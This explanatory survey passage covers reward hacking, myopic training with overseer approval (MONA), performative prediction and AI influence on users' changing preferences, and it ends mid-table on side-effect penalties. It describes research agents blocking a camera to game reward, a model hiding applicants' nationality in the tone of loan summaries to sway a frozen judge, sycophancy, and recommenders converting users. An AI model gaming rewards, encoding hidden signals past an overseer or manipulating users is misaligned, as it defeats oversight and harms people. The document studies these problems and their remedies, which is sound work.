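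The researchers varied the optimisation horizon from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). The horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count when training adjusts an action. With perfect approval and a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack earned reward in fewer steps and eventually from all of them. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, longer horizons became safe. To use this result to set the horizon, a developer would need to know how many steps the hack takes, which nobody knows for an undiscovered hack.

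They also trained a neural network on the task with PPO. In one run, the network started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to push in a single box instead. MONA therefore stopped rewarding a hack that the agent already knew, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering it.

### How accurate the overseer must be

The approval in that experiment came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, which no real overseer could match. To imitate a worse overseer, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval. The one-step agent then did the right thing less consistently, but looking several steps ahead compensated for the noise. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. Lindner put the workable range at about 5 to 15 steps. More noise narrows the range by raising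 its lower end, because the agent needs a longer horizon to do better than its overseer, while the hack becomes possible at about the same horizon as before.

Lindner was surprised by how little the noise mattered, but he also called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. It is as likely to penalise the first step of a hack as to reward it. Raters who consistently overvalue encouragement or visible effort make more dangerous errors, and the experiment did not include such raters.

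In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the computed approval with a learned one. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether the agent would do the intended thing and one to predict whether it would hack, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The table compares the best run with the original researchers' PPO results, which Heath took from their released data.

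| Training | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, computed approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each configuration once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. One of the classifiers had also learned to predict the hack. MONA's main appeal is that it should work even when the overseer doesn't know what to look for.

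### How outcomes get back into the approval

MONA is safer than ordinary reinforcement learning only because its overseer's approval leaves out some ways of earning reward. If the overseer could predict exactly the highest total reward still available after each action, maximising immediate reward plus that prediction would select the same actions as ordinary reinforcement learning, including any hacks.

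Farquhar and colleagues showed how easily an action's reward can again depend on later events. In their loan task, a model first summarises an application and then decides on it from the summary alone. The researchers had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Although training still optimised only one step at a time, the trained model soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to the tone. Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover this case because the approval depends on a later event, which creates a new path from the action to the reward.

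The paper ranks ways of forming approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this action.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulator, and the result sets the approval.
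5. The agent finishes the task in the simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. The first is very restrictive because it limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out, though it still allows some improvement on the overseer. They prove that if approval equals the reward an expert could expect after taking over, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert, because at every step it can choose the expert's action or a better one. But their ranking of the options rests largely on an argument about incentives, and they leave most of it for others to test.

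The third option has a particular weakness because traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would see the high price and approve without knowing the reason for it.

Filan, drawing on a 2020 post by the researcher Richard Ngo, thinks this could also happen with human overseers. An overseer who doesn't know that a step sets up a hack gives it no extra credit, and one who fully understands the hack rejects it. The danger arises when an overseer can foresee the good result but not the bad means. In Filan's example, someone approves a new corporate structure because it will clearly make money, without seeing that the money will come from something shady. Lindner accepted that prediction markets could fail in this way but found it hard to think of realistic cases with a person imagining the future. Filan's example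 seems realistic enough, since managers often approve plans because of the forecast results without following every step.

### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers relied on a penalty for long code to discourage this. Sycophancy also remains, since a flattering reply earns approval immediately.

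Farquhar and colleagues still consider this progress, because a single step gives an agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer and less time to reach situations that people don't understand. This benefit depends on how much the agent can do in one step, so they advise making steps small enough that the overseer can judge each one accurately and no single step can cause unacceptable harm. A chatbot's reply is a natural choice of step, but one reply can persuade someone to resign.

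The method also excludes good plans that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and people can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur.

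An experiment like that would help, because the existing ones give little evidence about this drawback. The researchers deliberately built tasks in which ordinary training leads to reward hacking, and MONA's true performance was better on those tasks. On tasks with a reliable reward, it would presumably often be worse. Approval is also expensive to collect, and Lindner thought collecting it would probably cost more than the simpler optimisation saves.

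For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, and advise developers to improve their monitoring first. They make an exception for safety properties where even rare disguised failures are intolerable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor. They compare ordinary training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect. Their general advice, from 2025, holds only while people can find and fix reward hacks before they do catastrophic harm.

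### Corrupted outcomes and flattering predictions

Liang and colleagues worry that an assistant will learn to make raters' predictions too favorable, so their method, RLHS, has raters judge simulated outcomes instead. Farquhar and colleagues keep to predictions because an agent might learn to corrupt the outcome. They mention RLHS and argue that, for future systems with superhuman abilities, it would be safer to use foresight feedback and deal with overly favorable predictions by other means, such as giving overseers better tools.

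Each method can fail where the other works. In the earlier job-offer example, the encouraging reply scored higher when the user predicted the outcome, and the careful reply scored higher when a simulator with accurate odds did. If the user is the overseer, MONA rewards the encouraging reply. A separate overseer who knew how often such firms fail could rank the replies correctly without a simulator. MONA's resistance to flattery therefore depends on who gives the approval.

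The questionnaire example has the opposite result. A simulator could predict a miserable year for the user and still have her simulated self confirm that she has a job. If that answer sets the rating, hindsight training rewards asking the easy question, while MONA rewards asking it only if the overseer thinks it is a good question.

| Training signal | Is there a reward for corrupting a later score? | Is there a reward for flattering a prediction? |
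|---|---|---|
| Real outcome | Yes, if the measured outcome improves | No, unless the flattery also affects the measurement |
| Overseer's approval (MONA) | No, unless the step that sets it up also earns approval | Yes, if it convinces the overseer |
| Simulated outcome (RLHS) | Yes, if the simulation reproduces the corrupted score | Less, but there is a reward for choices that the simulator overrates |

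The simulated outcomes in RLHS probably satisfy the wording of MONA's ban on observed consequences but not its purpose. Neither paper addresses this directly, so this is an inference from their definitions. Farquhar and colleagues say that approval should not depend on "direct observations of the consequences of the agent's action", and simulated consequences have not actually happened. But by the reasoning behind Theorem 3.1, an incentive exists whenever the action can affect the reward through later events, whether those events are real or simulated. The frozen model in the loan task was also a kind of simulation, and hacking returned there.

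How much this matters depends on what the simulator receives. The frozen model read text written by the trained model, so the trained model could hide a message in it. In Liang and colleagues' shop example, the simulator doesn't need the conversation, so the assistant has little to corrupt. Simulating a year in a new job would give the assistant much more to corrupt, especially if it kept acting during that year. That would be the fifth option in the ranking above, which gives up most of MONA's benefits.

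Even real consequences may be acceptable in small amounts. In the comments on the blog post, a member of the MONA team recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, to avoid simple mistakes such as approving a click on the wrong link. An agent has far less room for a hack in the page that opens after a click than in a year of simulated events.

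A developer could also use a simulator to inform the overseer without letting the simulated score determine the approval. Lindner suggested that people may be more sceptical when a simulation shows them in advance how they would come to approve of something than when they rate it at the end. An overseer who watched the simulated user's miserable year, and then saw her answer that she still had a job, might well reject the questionnaire. But this depends on the overseer noticing the problem, and MONA is meant to protect people from problems they don't notice.

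## Actions that change the context or the person judging

An assistant that writes an easy questionnaire corrupts a measurement, but an attentive overseer could spot the bad questions. Even an accurate measurement can mislead when the system's actions have changed the people being measured. A loan changes the borrower's credit score, and a year of advice can change what a user wants from a job. A developer who waits for the outcome then gets an accurate report from people the system has already changed.

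### Equal lending and later credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank that lends to two groups with different credit scores. In their simulations, repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so on average a loan helps anyone whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits only from people whose chance is above 80%. A bank that maximises profit therefore refuses some people whom a loan would help, but it doesn't lower either group's average score.

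Demographic parity, a common fairness rule, requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Suppose group A has 100 members and group B has 500, and the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default.

| Chance of repaying | People in A | People in B | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 350 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
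| 70% | 20 | 0 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 40% | 60 | 150 | −2.0 | −60 |

Without the rule, the bank lends only to the people in the top row, who make up 20% of A and 70% of B. Group A's average score rises by 10.5 points. With the rule, the bank could cut lending to B or expand lending to A. Lending to 70% of both groups earns it 115 units, compared with 100 for lending to 40% of both and 60 for lending to 20%. It chooses 70% because B is so much larger that the profit from lending to B outweighs the losses from lending to A.

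Group A now gets 70 loans, 30 of them to people who will probably default. On average, 44 borrowers repay and 26 default, so A's average score falls by 6 points. A comparison of lending rates on the day of the loans would show only that they were equal.

Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black and white borrowers as the two groups. Equal lending rates lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan. They didn't when a default cost ten times that profit, because the bank then lent so cautiously to everyone that equalising the rates didn't lead to excessive lending. Equalising lending rates only among people who would repay caused no decline in either case. This second rule isn't always safer, though, since Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can raise or lower the average score,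 depending on the two groups and the bank's costs.

They propose instead to maximise the disadvantaged group's average score directly, with a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the example above, the bank would lend to the 40 people in A whose chance of repaying is at least 70%. These loans would raise A's average score by 12 points and cost the bank 10 of the 185 units it could otherwise earn.

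This solution depends on how well the bank predicts the effect of loans on scores. The scores and repayment records in the study are real, but the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions. The model also assumes that a refusal has no effect on a person's score, which makes generous lending look worse than it would if refusals did harm. If the bank underestimates group A's ability to repay, it lends too little to that group, and a rule that pushes it to lend more is less likely to make it lend too much.

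Liu and colleagues follow one round of lending. In a second round, the 26 people who defaulted would look riskier, partly because of loans the bank should never have made. A bank that used the new scores without allowing for this would mistake damage from its own policy for a trait of the borrowers.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The bank can also cause defaults through the interest rates it charges. If it predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it charges a higher rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the predicted outcome.

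Let $m$ be the setting of a predictive model and $\mathcal{D}(m)$ the distribution of cases that results from using it. The loss $\ell(z; m)$ is the model's error on a case $z$. A model $m_S$ is performatively stable if no other model predicts better on the cases that $m_S$ itself produces:

$$m_S = \arg\min_{m} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(m_S)}\, \ell(z; m)$$

A model $m_O$ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the cases that it produces:

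$$m_O = \arg\min_{m} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(m)}\, \ell(z; m)$$

A model is stable if no other model would do better on the population that results from deploying it, and optimal if no other model would do better when each is evaluated on the population that its own deployment would produce.

One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a biased coin, can be retold with loans. Suppose a model predicts that a high-risk applicant defaults with probability $0.5 + m$ and a low-risk one with probability $0.5 - m$. These predictions affect the interest rates applicants are charged, which make the actual probabilities $0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2m$ and $0.5 - 0.2 - 0.2m$.

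If the bank begins by charging everyone the same rate, 70% of high-risk applicants default. A model trained on those records predicts 70%, so the bank raises their rates, and 74% default. The retrained model predicts 74%, the bank raises their rates again, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual default rates both settle at 75%.

| Model | Predicted default, high-risk applicants | Actual default, high-risk applicants | Average squared error |
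|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone ($m = 0$) | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| Stable ($m = 0.25$) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal ($m \approx 0.33$) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates the risk. It loses some accuracy by doing so, but it also pushes more high-risk applicants into default and more low-risk ones into repaying, which makes both kinds easier to predict. In general, if $\mu$ is the part of the risk that exists regardless of the model (0.2 here) and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the model's influence (also 0.2), the stable setting is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the two coincide only when the model has no influence.

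"Optimal" here refers only to the error. Neither model is chosen for its effect on borrowers, and high-risk applicants default more often under both than they would if the bank charged everyone the same.

Stability is the more worrying property for a developer who relies on late outcomes. The stable model predicts that 75% of high-risk applicants will default, and 75% do, however long the bank checks. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that the data it induces cannot show to be suboptimal. The bank could discover how much its rates contribute to the defaults by charging some high-risk applicants a lower rate at random, but it has no reason to try while its predictions keep coming true.

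Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change to the model changes the population only slightly. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close. These conditions can fail in ordinary cases. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that decision-makers often act on a threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction can turn a refusal into a loan. The theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same population, which seems doubtful for a system that people talk to for months and learn from.

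### Earlier and later selves

An assistant can fall into the same kind of loop with one person. Suppose it predicts that a user dislikes being challenged, so it agrees with her, and after a year she does dislike it. Her ratings then confirm the prediction. The bank could still count defaults, but the developer has only the user's judgement to go on, which has changed.

Earlier sections represented a user's preferences as a fixed $\theta$. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues give preferences a time index and let the system's actions change them. At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$ and the person in "cognitive state" $\theta_t$, which covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The system's action $a_t$ helps to determine both $s_{t+1}$ and $\theta_{t+1}$. Since each cognitive state can evaluate the same events differently,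 someone has to decide whose evaluation counts. Three obvious choices for a period of $H$ steps are

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In the main example, a recommender system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates each day without them at 10 points and each day with them at −100. If he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he'll rate each day with them at 100 and each day without them at −100. Over ten days, the totals are as follows.

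| Whose evaluation counts | Bob left alone | Bob shown conspiracy theories daily |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob on each day | 100 | 800 |
| Bob at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

#### Judging by the later self

The final standard is attractive because people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But it lets the system change the person who will judge it, and here it favours converting Bob even if only one day counts. Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF resembles this standard, because the rater chooses between replies after reading them and being affected by them. Hindsight feedback has the same weakness, because it relies on the user's judgement after any such change.

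Another example is Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly but feel satisfied, and her high final rating would be sincere.

#### Judging each moment as it comes

Under the real-time standard, the rewards of many good days can outweigh a bad first day. Over two days, converting Bob scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three days, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for simple cases with two cognitive states and no way back, that a system that plans far enough ahead will always change the person if the average reward per step can be higher after the change than was possible before it.

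A shorter horizon, as in MONA, removes the incentive in Bob's case but can create others. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues therefore find no horizon that is safe in general. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation and makes manipulation less rewarding, but it can also leave out the long-term harm of influence that works immediately.

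#### Judging by the earlier self

Judging actions by Bob's original preferences protects him, but only because he started out not wanting conspiracy theories. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever lost interest. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of someone who endorses his own unhealthy thoughts would encourage those thoughts, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

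Judging an assistant by a person's initial preferences can also favor pushing him into a life he hates. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. The assistant that does best by his initial preferences talks him into becoming a poet and keeps him at it, while he rates every step at −10.

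#### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a standard that requires unanimity. A policy $\pi$ is "unambiguously desirable" if every cognitive state the person could reach considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing:

$$EU_{\theta}(\pi) \ge EU_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is a policy's expected total reward as judged in state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is inaction. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. This standard permits influence that every self would welcome, but it is so cautious that only inaction passes in Bob's case and often in others. It also gives a veto to selves that exist only if someone manipulates the person, which is strange. Inaction can also be hard to define, for the same reason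 that advice has no obvious default when we measure counterfactual harm.

Other standards have similar problems. A developer could judge by the preferences Bob would have developed without the system, but then the system gets no credit for helping him improve on them. A stricter rule forbids any change to the natural course of his preferences, which in most of the paper's examples again permits only inaction. The developer could also choose one version of Bob as the judge, such as Bob with full information. This is fine if the developer chooses well, but the formula doesn't help with the choice.

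### A tutor and a dependent user

Some influence is the whole purpose of a system. Suppose a tutor stops handing out answers and makes a student work through hard problems. She resents this at first, but after a term she values it and would be annoyed to get the answers for free. Now suppose an assistant encourages a user to consult it about every small decision. He would rather decide for himself at first, but after a few months he feels uneasy without it and rates it highly. (The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, who trusted the agreeable chatbot more and wanted to use it again, may have been at the start of something like this.)

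If both cases have the same numbers as Bob's, the standards can't tell them apart.

| Whose evaluation counts | Setting hard problems | Encouraging dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | Rejected | Rejected |
| The self at each moment | Accepted over three or more steps | Accepted over three or more steps |
| The later self | Accepted | Accepted |
| Every self | Rejected | Rejected |

Carroll and colleagues make this argument using the example of an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and the AI can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the states, actions and rewards can do both, because these are identical in the two cases.

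Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the description leaves too much out, but doubt that a developer could elicit everything relevant in practice. Still, some of the missing information seems obtainable. Most students choose to take a course, so a student's earlier self may already approve of hard problems. If she gives these problems 20 points instead of −100, every self prefers them to inaction and the unanimous standard accepts them. But consent at the start isn't enough by itself, because a user may also ask an assistant to make all his decisions for him.

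Another way to separate the cases is to check whether a preference depends on a false belief. If Bob likes conspiracy theories because he thinks they are true, a developer could ask what he would want if he knew they were false. This helps less with dependence, since a user may understand that he has become dependent on the assistant and still want it.

Looking at what each person can do without the system may be more informative. A student who has learned something can solve new problems in an exam without the tutor. A developer could ask the dependent user, with his agreement, to make a few decisions alone and see how he copes. This test replaces his judgement with the view that independence is good for him. That view seems right for small daily decisions, but less clearly right for, say, a disabled person who relies on an assistant to get around.

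Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting people directly evaluate changes in themselves, which their model doesn't allow. Alice could then say she would welcome losing her taste for fast food but not her concern for her health.

These examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues tested nothing on real users. They also assume that the developer knows what every possible self would want and how the system's actions lead from one self to another. That assumption is unrealistic, but it strengthens their point, because even perfect information doesn't settle which self should judge. They are still fairly optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

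### A mode for long-term well-being

For the same kind of advice, Anderson and colleagues propose that providers of language models offer at least one widely accessible mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users would have to opt in, and the ordinary assistant would remain available. Providers would openly make three choices that they currently make by default in training.

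The provider would measure regret, clarity and progress towards goals days or weeks after a conversation, and would judge whole series of conversations instead of single replies. Users could volunteer for follow-ups. The provider would use the results first for evaluation and later, if they proved valid, for training. Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with measures specific to the decision.

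They describe three kinds of training signal, which take increasing resources to produce. The first scores single replies for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view. The second trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their later results, ranking one that led to less regret above one that led to more.

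Current training mostly counts the user's satisfaction. The new mode would add constraints against harming other people, undermining the shared facts that public discussion depends on, and agreeing with some groups of users more readily than others. For example, when a user asks about a quarrel, the other person's interests would limit how far the assistant could take the user's side.

The user would choose the system's role from among a concierge, which does what she asks; a collaborator, which thinks the question through with her; and a coach, which challenges her. A coach would have to give a brief reason for its objections, based on her stated goals or on evidence, and she could overrule it. It would start with a nudge, then challenge her, and in serious cases suggest that she seek outside support.

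Anderson and colleagues consider the objection that follow-ups are too noisy and intrusive to train on. They agree that measurement is difficult and ask for minimal data from volunteers, but point out that engagement and retention also affect people's lives and get less scrutiny. They also argue against leaving the model alone and adding safeguards to the product around it, because those safeguards would constantly conflict with a model trained for immediate approval. This is plausible, but they haven't built a model trained on follow-ups, so nobody knows how much the retraining would add.

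#### The charge of paternalism

The most serious objection is that a company would be deciding what is good for people and then steering them towards it. Anderson and colleagues rely on choice, reversibility and transparency to address this. The user selects the mode, sees the reasons for any pushback, and can change her goal or leave at any time. They admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design still influence what people choose, and they want providers to audit these too.

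This answers the worry about coercion well, but it is less complete on the problem of changing selves, which the proposal doesn't discuss in those terms. Suppose Alice selects the coach and tells it that she wants to eat better. When she later asks for fast food, the coach can object, but she can overrule it, so her current preference prevails. A mode that held her to her original request would respect her earlier preference but feel far more paternalistic to her later self. Letting people override the coach seems the better default for an assistant, but it favors Alice's later self over her earlier one, and she can't get the firm refusal she asked for.

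The later Alice also answers the follow-up survey. If the assistant has soothed her worries about her health, she will report little regret, and a training signal based on regret will reward the soothing. Progress towards goals is a safer measure if the provider uses the goals she stated at the start, though this lowers the score of an assistant that helped her see that a goal was mistaken. Recording both her earlier and later answers, and having a person review cases where they disagree, would at least stop the later answer from replacing the earlier one unnoticed. Results that don't depend on her opinion, such as her blood pressure, would also help, but somebody has to decide that they matter.

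Reversibility works best when the mode has not changed the user's preferences. Someone who has come to depend on her coach can switch it off at any time, but she may no longer want to. A provider could ask her at the start which changes in herself she would welcome and which would be a reason to stop, then show her the answers a few months later.

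## Acting before the true objective is known

The user may need months in her new job before she knows what she wants from it, and in the meantime her assistant has to act on an objective that may turn out to be wrong. The assistant can prepare for this by treating the objective as evidence of what people want, and by avoiding actions that a later correction couldn't undo.

### A written objective as evidence

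In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward has no penalty for lava. A robot that optimizes this reward as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

The proposed robot asks instead which true objectives could have led her to write this reward, given the places she had in mind. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights she wrote for features such as time spent on grass, $w^*$ the weights she would really want, and $\tilde{M}$ the environment she was thinking of. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average amount of each feature that the robot meets when it follows her written reward in $\tilde{M}$. The model assumes that

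$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, w^{*\top} \tilde{\phi}\right)$$

so she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would really value. The number $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

Since $\tilde{M}$ contains no lava, the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero, and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot therefore learns something about grass from the written reward but nothing about lava, because a true objective that heavily penalises lava explains that reward as well as one that ignores it.

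Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for raising users' salaries and tests it only on people changing jobs within one city. An objective that also subtracts the cost of moving would rank those jobs the same way, so the tests don't show which objective the developer meant. The assistant should therefore be less sure of its objective when a job is in another city.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. If the true weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward will cross lava to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible weights and have the robot choose the route that does best under the worst of them. If the worst weight is −10, the robot goes round the lava unless the detour reduces its reward by more than 10.

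They tested this on simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground, using a reward the designer had specified for maps without lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It also avoided lava when it had only raw measurements, with no lava indicator. Both this robot and the one that took the reward literally did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

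A drawback of this caution is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, since a reward means little unless compared with an alternative. If the reference point is the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Measuring counterfactual harm raises a similar problem, because someone has to choose the default.

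### A game in which the answer comes later

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. An agent that expects an answer has a further reason to be careful, because a careless action could leave it unable to use that answer. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* models this situation as a delayed specification game.

A human knows the true objective $R$, while the agent knows only $\mathcal{D}$, a probability distribution over the objectives that $R$ might be. At a random time $t$, the human tells the agent $R$. The agent learns nothing more about $R$ before then and cannot affect $t$. Once it knows $R$, it should maximise it, so the difficult question is how to act beforehand. An Uber driver without a passenger has a similar problem, and does well to wait close to many likely passengers.

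Theorem 2.7 of the paper splits the agent's expected score, scaled to an amount per step, into two parts:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^i \bar{R}(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\, \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t, \gamma)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the state at step $i$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar{R}(s)$ is the reward in state $s$ averaged over the possible objectives. The first term covers what the agent earns while it is still guessing. The second covers what it can achieve once it knows the answer, with

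$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^*(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

where $V_R^*(s, \gamma)$ is the total discounted reward available from $s$ to an agent that knows $R$ and acts perfectly. Power in this sense is the average ability to achieve whichever objective turns out to be right.

If the agent never learns the true objective, the best it can do is maximise $\bar{R}$. If it does not discount the future ($\gamma = 1$), only the second term matters.

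This agent maximises expected reward and is not risk-averse. The robot facing lava needed worst-case planning because it never expected to learn more. If it knew the engineer would soon tell it about lava, maximising expected reward could be enough to keep it off the lava until then, because driving in would leave it unable to use that information.

### How long it is worth waiting

Suppose the human has the same probability $p$ of speaking at each step, so that the expected delay is $1/p$ steps. Theorem 2.9 shows that the agent's best behaviour before the answer is to maximise an ordinary reward,

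$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,V^*(s)$$

with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $V^*(s)$ is the average of $V_R^*(s, \gamma)$ over the possible objectives. This makes the problem much easier to compute, because the agent no longer has to plan explicitly around a hidden objective.

For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the user will eventually want either to settle in the new city or to return home, with equal probability. Her assistant can keep both options open, which gives a reward of 0 per month until she knows her goal, then 1 per month once she moves to the city she wants. Or it can irreversibly commit her now to a flat halfway between the two cities, which gives a reward of 0.6 per month under either goal.

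- While she waits, the average reward is 0. If the answer came now, she would get 0 this month and 1 in every later month, so $V^* = 0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$. Therefore $R' = 9p$.
- In the flat, the average reward is 0.6 and $V^* = 0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$, so $R' = 0.6(1-p) + 6p$.

Waiting is better when $9p > 0.6(1-p) + 6p$, which simplifies to $p > 1/6$, so the assistant should wait if the expected delay is under six months. Dividing each $R'$ by $1 - (1-p)\gamma$ gives the total value of sticking with that choice until the answer comes.

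| Expected delay | Value of waiting | Value of the halfway flat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.2 | 6 |
| 4 months | 6.9 | 6 |
| 6 months | 6.0 | 6 |
| 10 months | 4.7 | 6 |

The assistant could also guess one of the two goals and commit to it, but an irreversible guess is right only half the time, so its expected value is just 5. How long it is worth waiting instead depends heavily on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting is better than guessing for any expected delay under 66 months.

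Economists call the gain from keeping choices open until more is known option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a classic account in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the decision whether to develop a natural area. If development is irreversible and people will later know more about its benefits, preserving the area has extra value, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. A comparison of expected costs and benefits that treats the decision as now or never leaves this value out. In the example above, such a comparison would always favour the flat, because 0.6 is more than both 0 and the 0.5 expected from a guess.

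### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

Computing $R'$ requires knowing $\mathcal{D}$, which developers usually don't. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method meant to work without that knowledge. AUP gives the agent a set of auxiliary objectives, which can be random, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them.

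Let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the total reward the agent could earn on auxiliary objective $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing. The agent maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary objectives, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner leaves one at 10 but cuts the other to 4. The change is 6 out of 20, or 0.3, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the penalty is about 0.2. The hope is that an agent which can still pursue many arbitrary objectives can also still pursue the right one.

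Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid environments. The last two columns of the table show variants of the method.

| Test | What the agent should avoid | No penalty | AUP | Penalty for losses only | Compared with never having acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
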